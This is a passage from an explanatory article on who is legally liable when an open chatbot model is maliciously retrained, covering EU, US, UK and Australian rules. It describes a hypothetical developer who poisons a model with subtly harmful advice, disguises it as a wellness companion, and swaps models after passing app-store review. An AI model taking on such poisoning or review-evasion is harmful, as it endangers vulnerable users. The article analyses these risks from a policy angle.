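The judge also allowed a claim that Google was liable as a component supplier, based on allegations that it had played a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. A company that only publishes weights, and has no contact with the person who misuses them, would presumably have a much stronger defence.

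The EU's revised product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, cover software and medically recognised psychological harm. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control counts as a manufacturer. That would put responsibility for a maliciously retrained chatbot mainly on the person who retrained it, though software developed and supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt.

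### An anonymous developer

A developer could download an open model, train it on subtly bad advice about medication and relationships, and run it as a free companion app under a false name. The developer could also upload the weights to a hosting platform and describe them as a supportive wellness model.

This developer would be breaking several rules. The EU ban would apply if the app exploited children or people with a disability there. California and New York would require the same safeguards as from any other companion app operator, and injured users could try to sue. If the developer meant to encourage serious self-harm, the British offence might apply too. But the developer would be hard to find, might live in a country that doesn't cooperate, and could reopen the app under another name. The lawsuits JCOTS lists are all against companies with known addresses.

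The original maker of the model would be easy to find, but it would have few duties towards users of the altered version. It may have to document the model, and the EU requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce severe risks. It could forbid harmful uses in its licence, but an anonymous developer would ignore the ban. Holding the maker liable for every later change would discourage companies from releasing open models that hospitals and researchers can use.

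Hosting platforms do not normally have to inspect every upload. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, they must provide a way to report illegal content, and they can lose their liability protection if they know about such content and fail to act promptly. In the US, hosts have broad protection from civil claims over what their users upload, though it is unclear how far this extends to model weights. In either place, a platform can act only after someone has worked out that a friendly-seeming wellness model is harmful.

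App stores are in a better position because they deal directly with the operator and can reject or remove its app. Australia's codes required them to assess by September 2026 what they must do to keep children from harmful material, including material about self-harm and disordered eating. However, the chatbot usually runs on the operator's server, so the operator could pass the store's review with a safe model and switch to the harmful one the next day. The operator could also avoid the stores by offering the chatbot on a website.

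An honest companion app company might also adopt the uploaded weights. It would then be an identifiable operator whose users could complain. Under Australia's online safety rules, the regulator, eSafety, can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million per breach, and it holds that companies remain responsible for filtering messages and replies even when outsiders trained the model. The law has the most leverage here because such a company can test a model before using it and has a lot to lose if it doesn't.

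The law can do little when a person downloads the weights and talks to the model on their own computer. No operator is there to filter the replies or notice a crisis, and there is no app store to complain to. If the person is hurt, investigators might find the model on the computer and compare it with the original, but they would still need evidence of who trained it and why.
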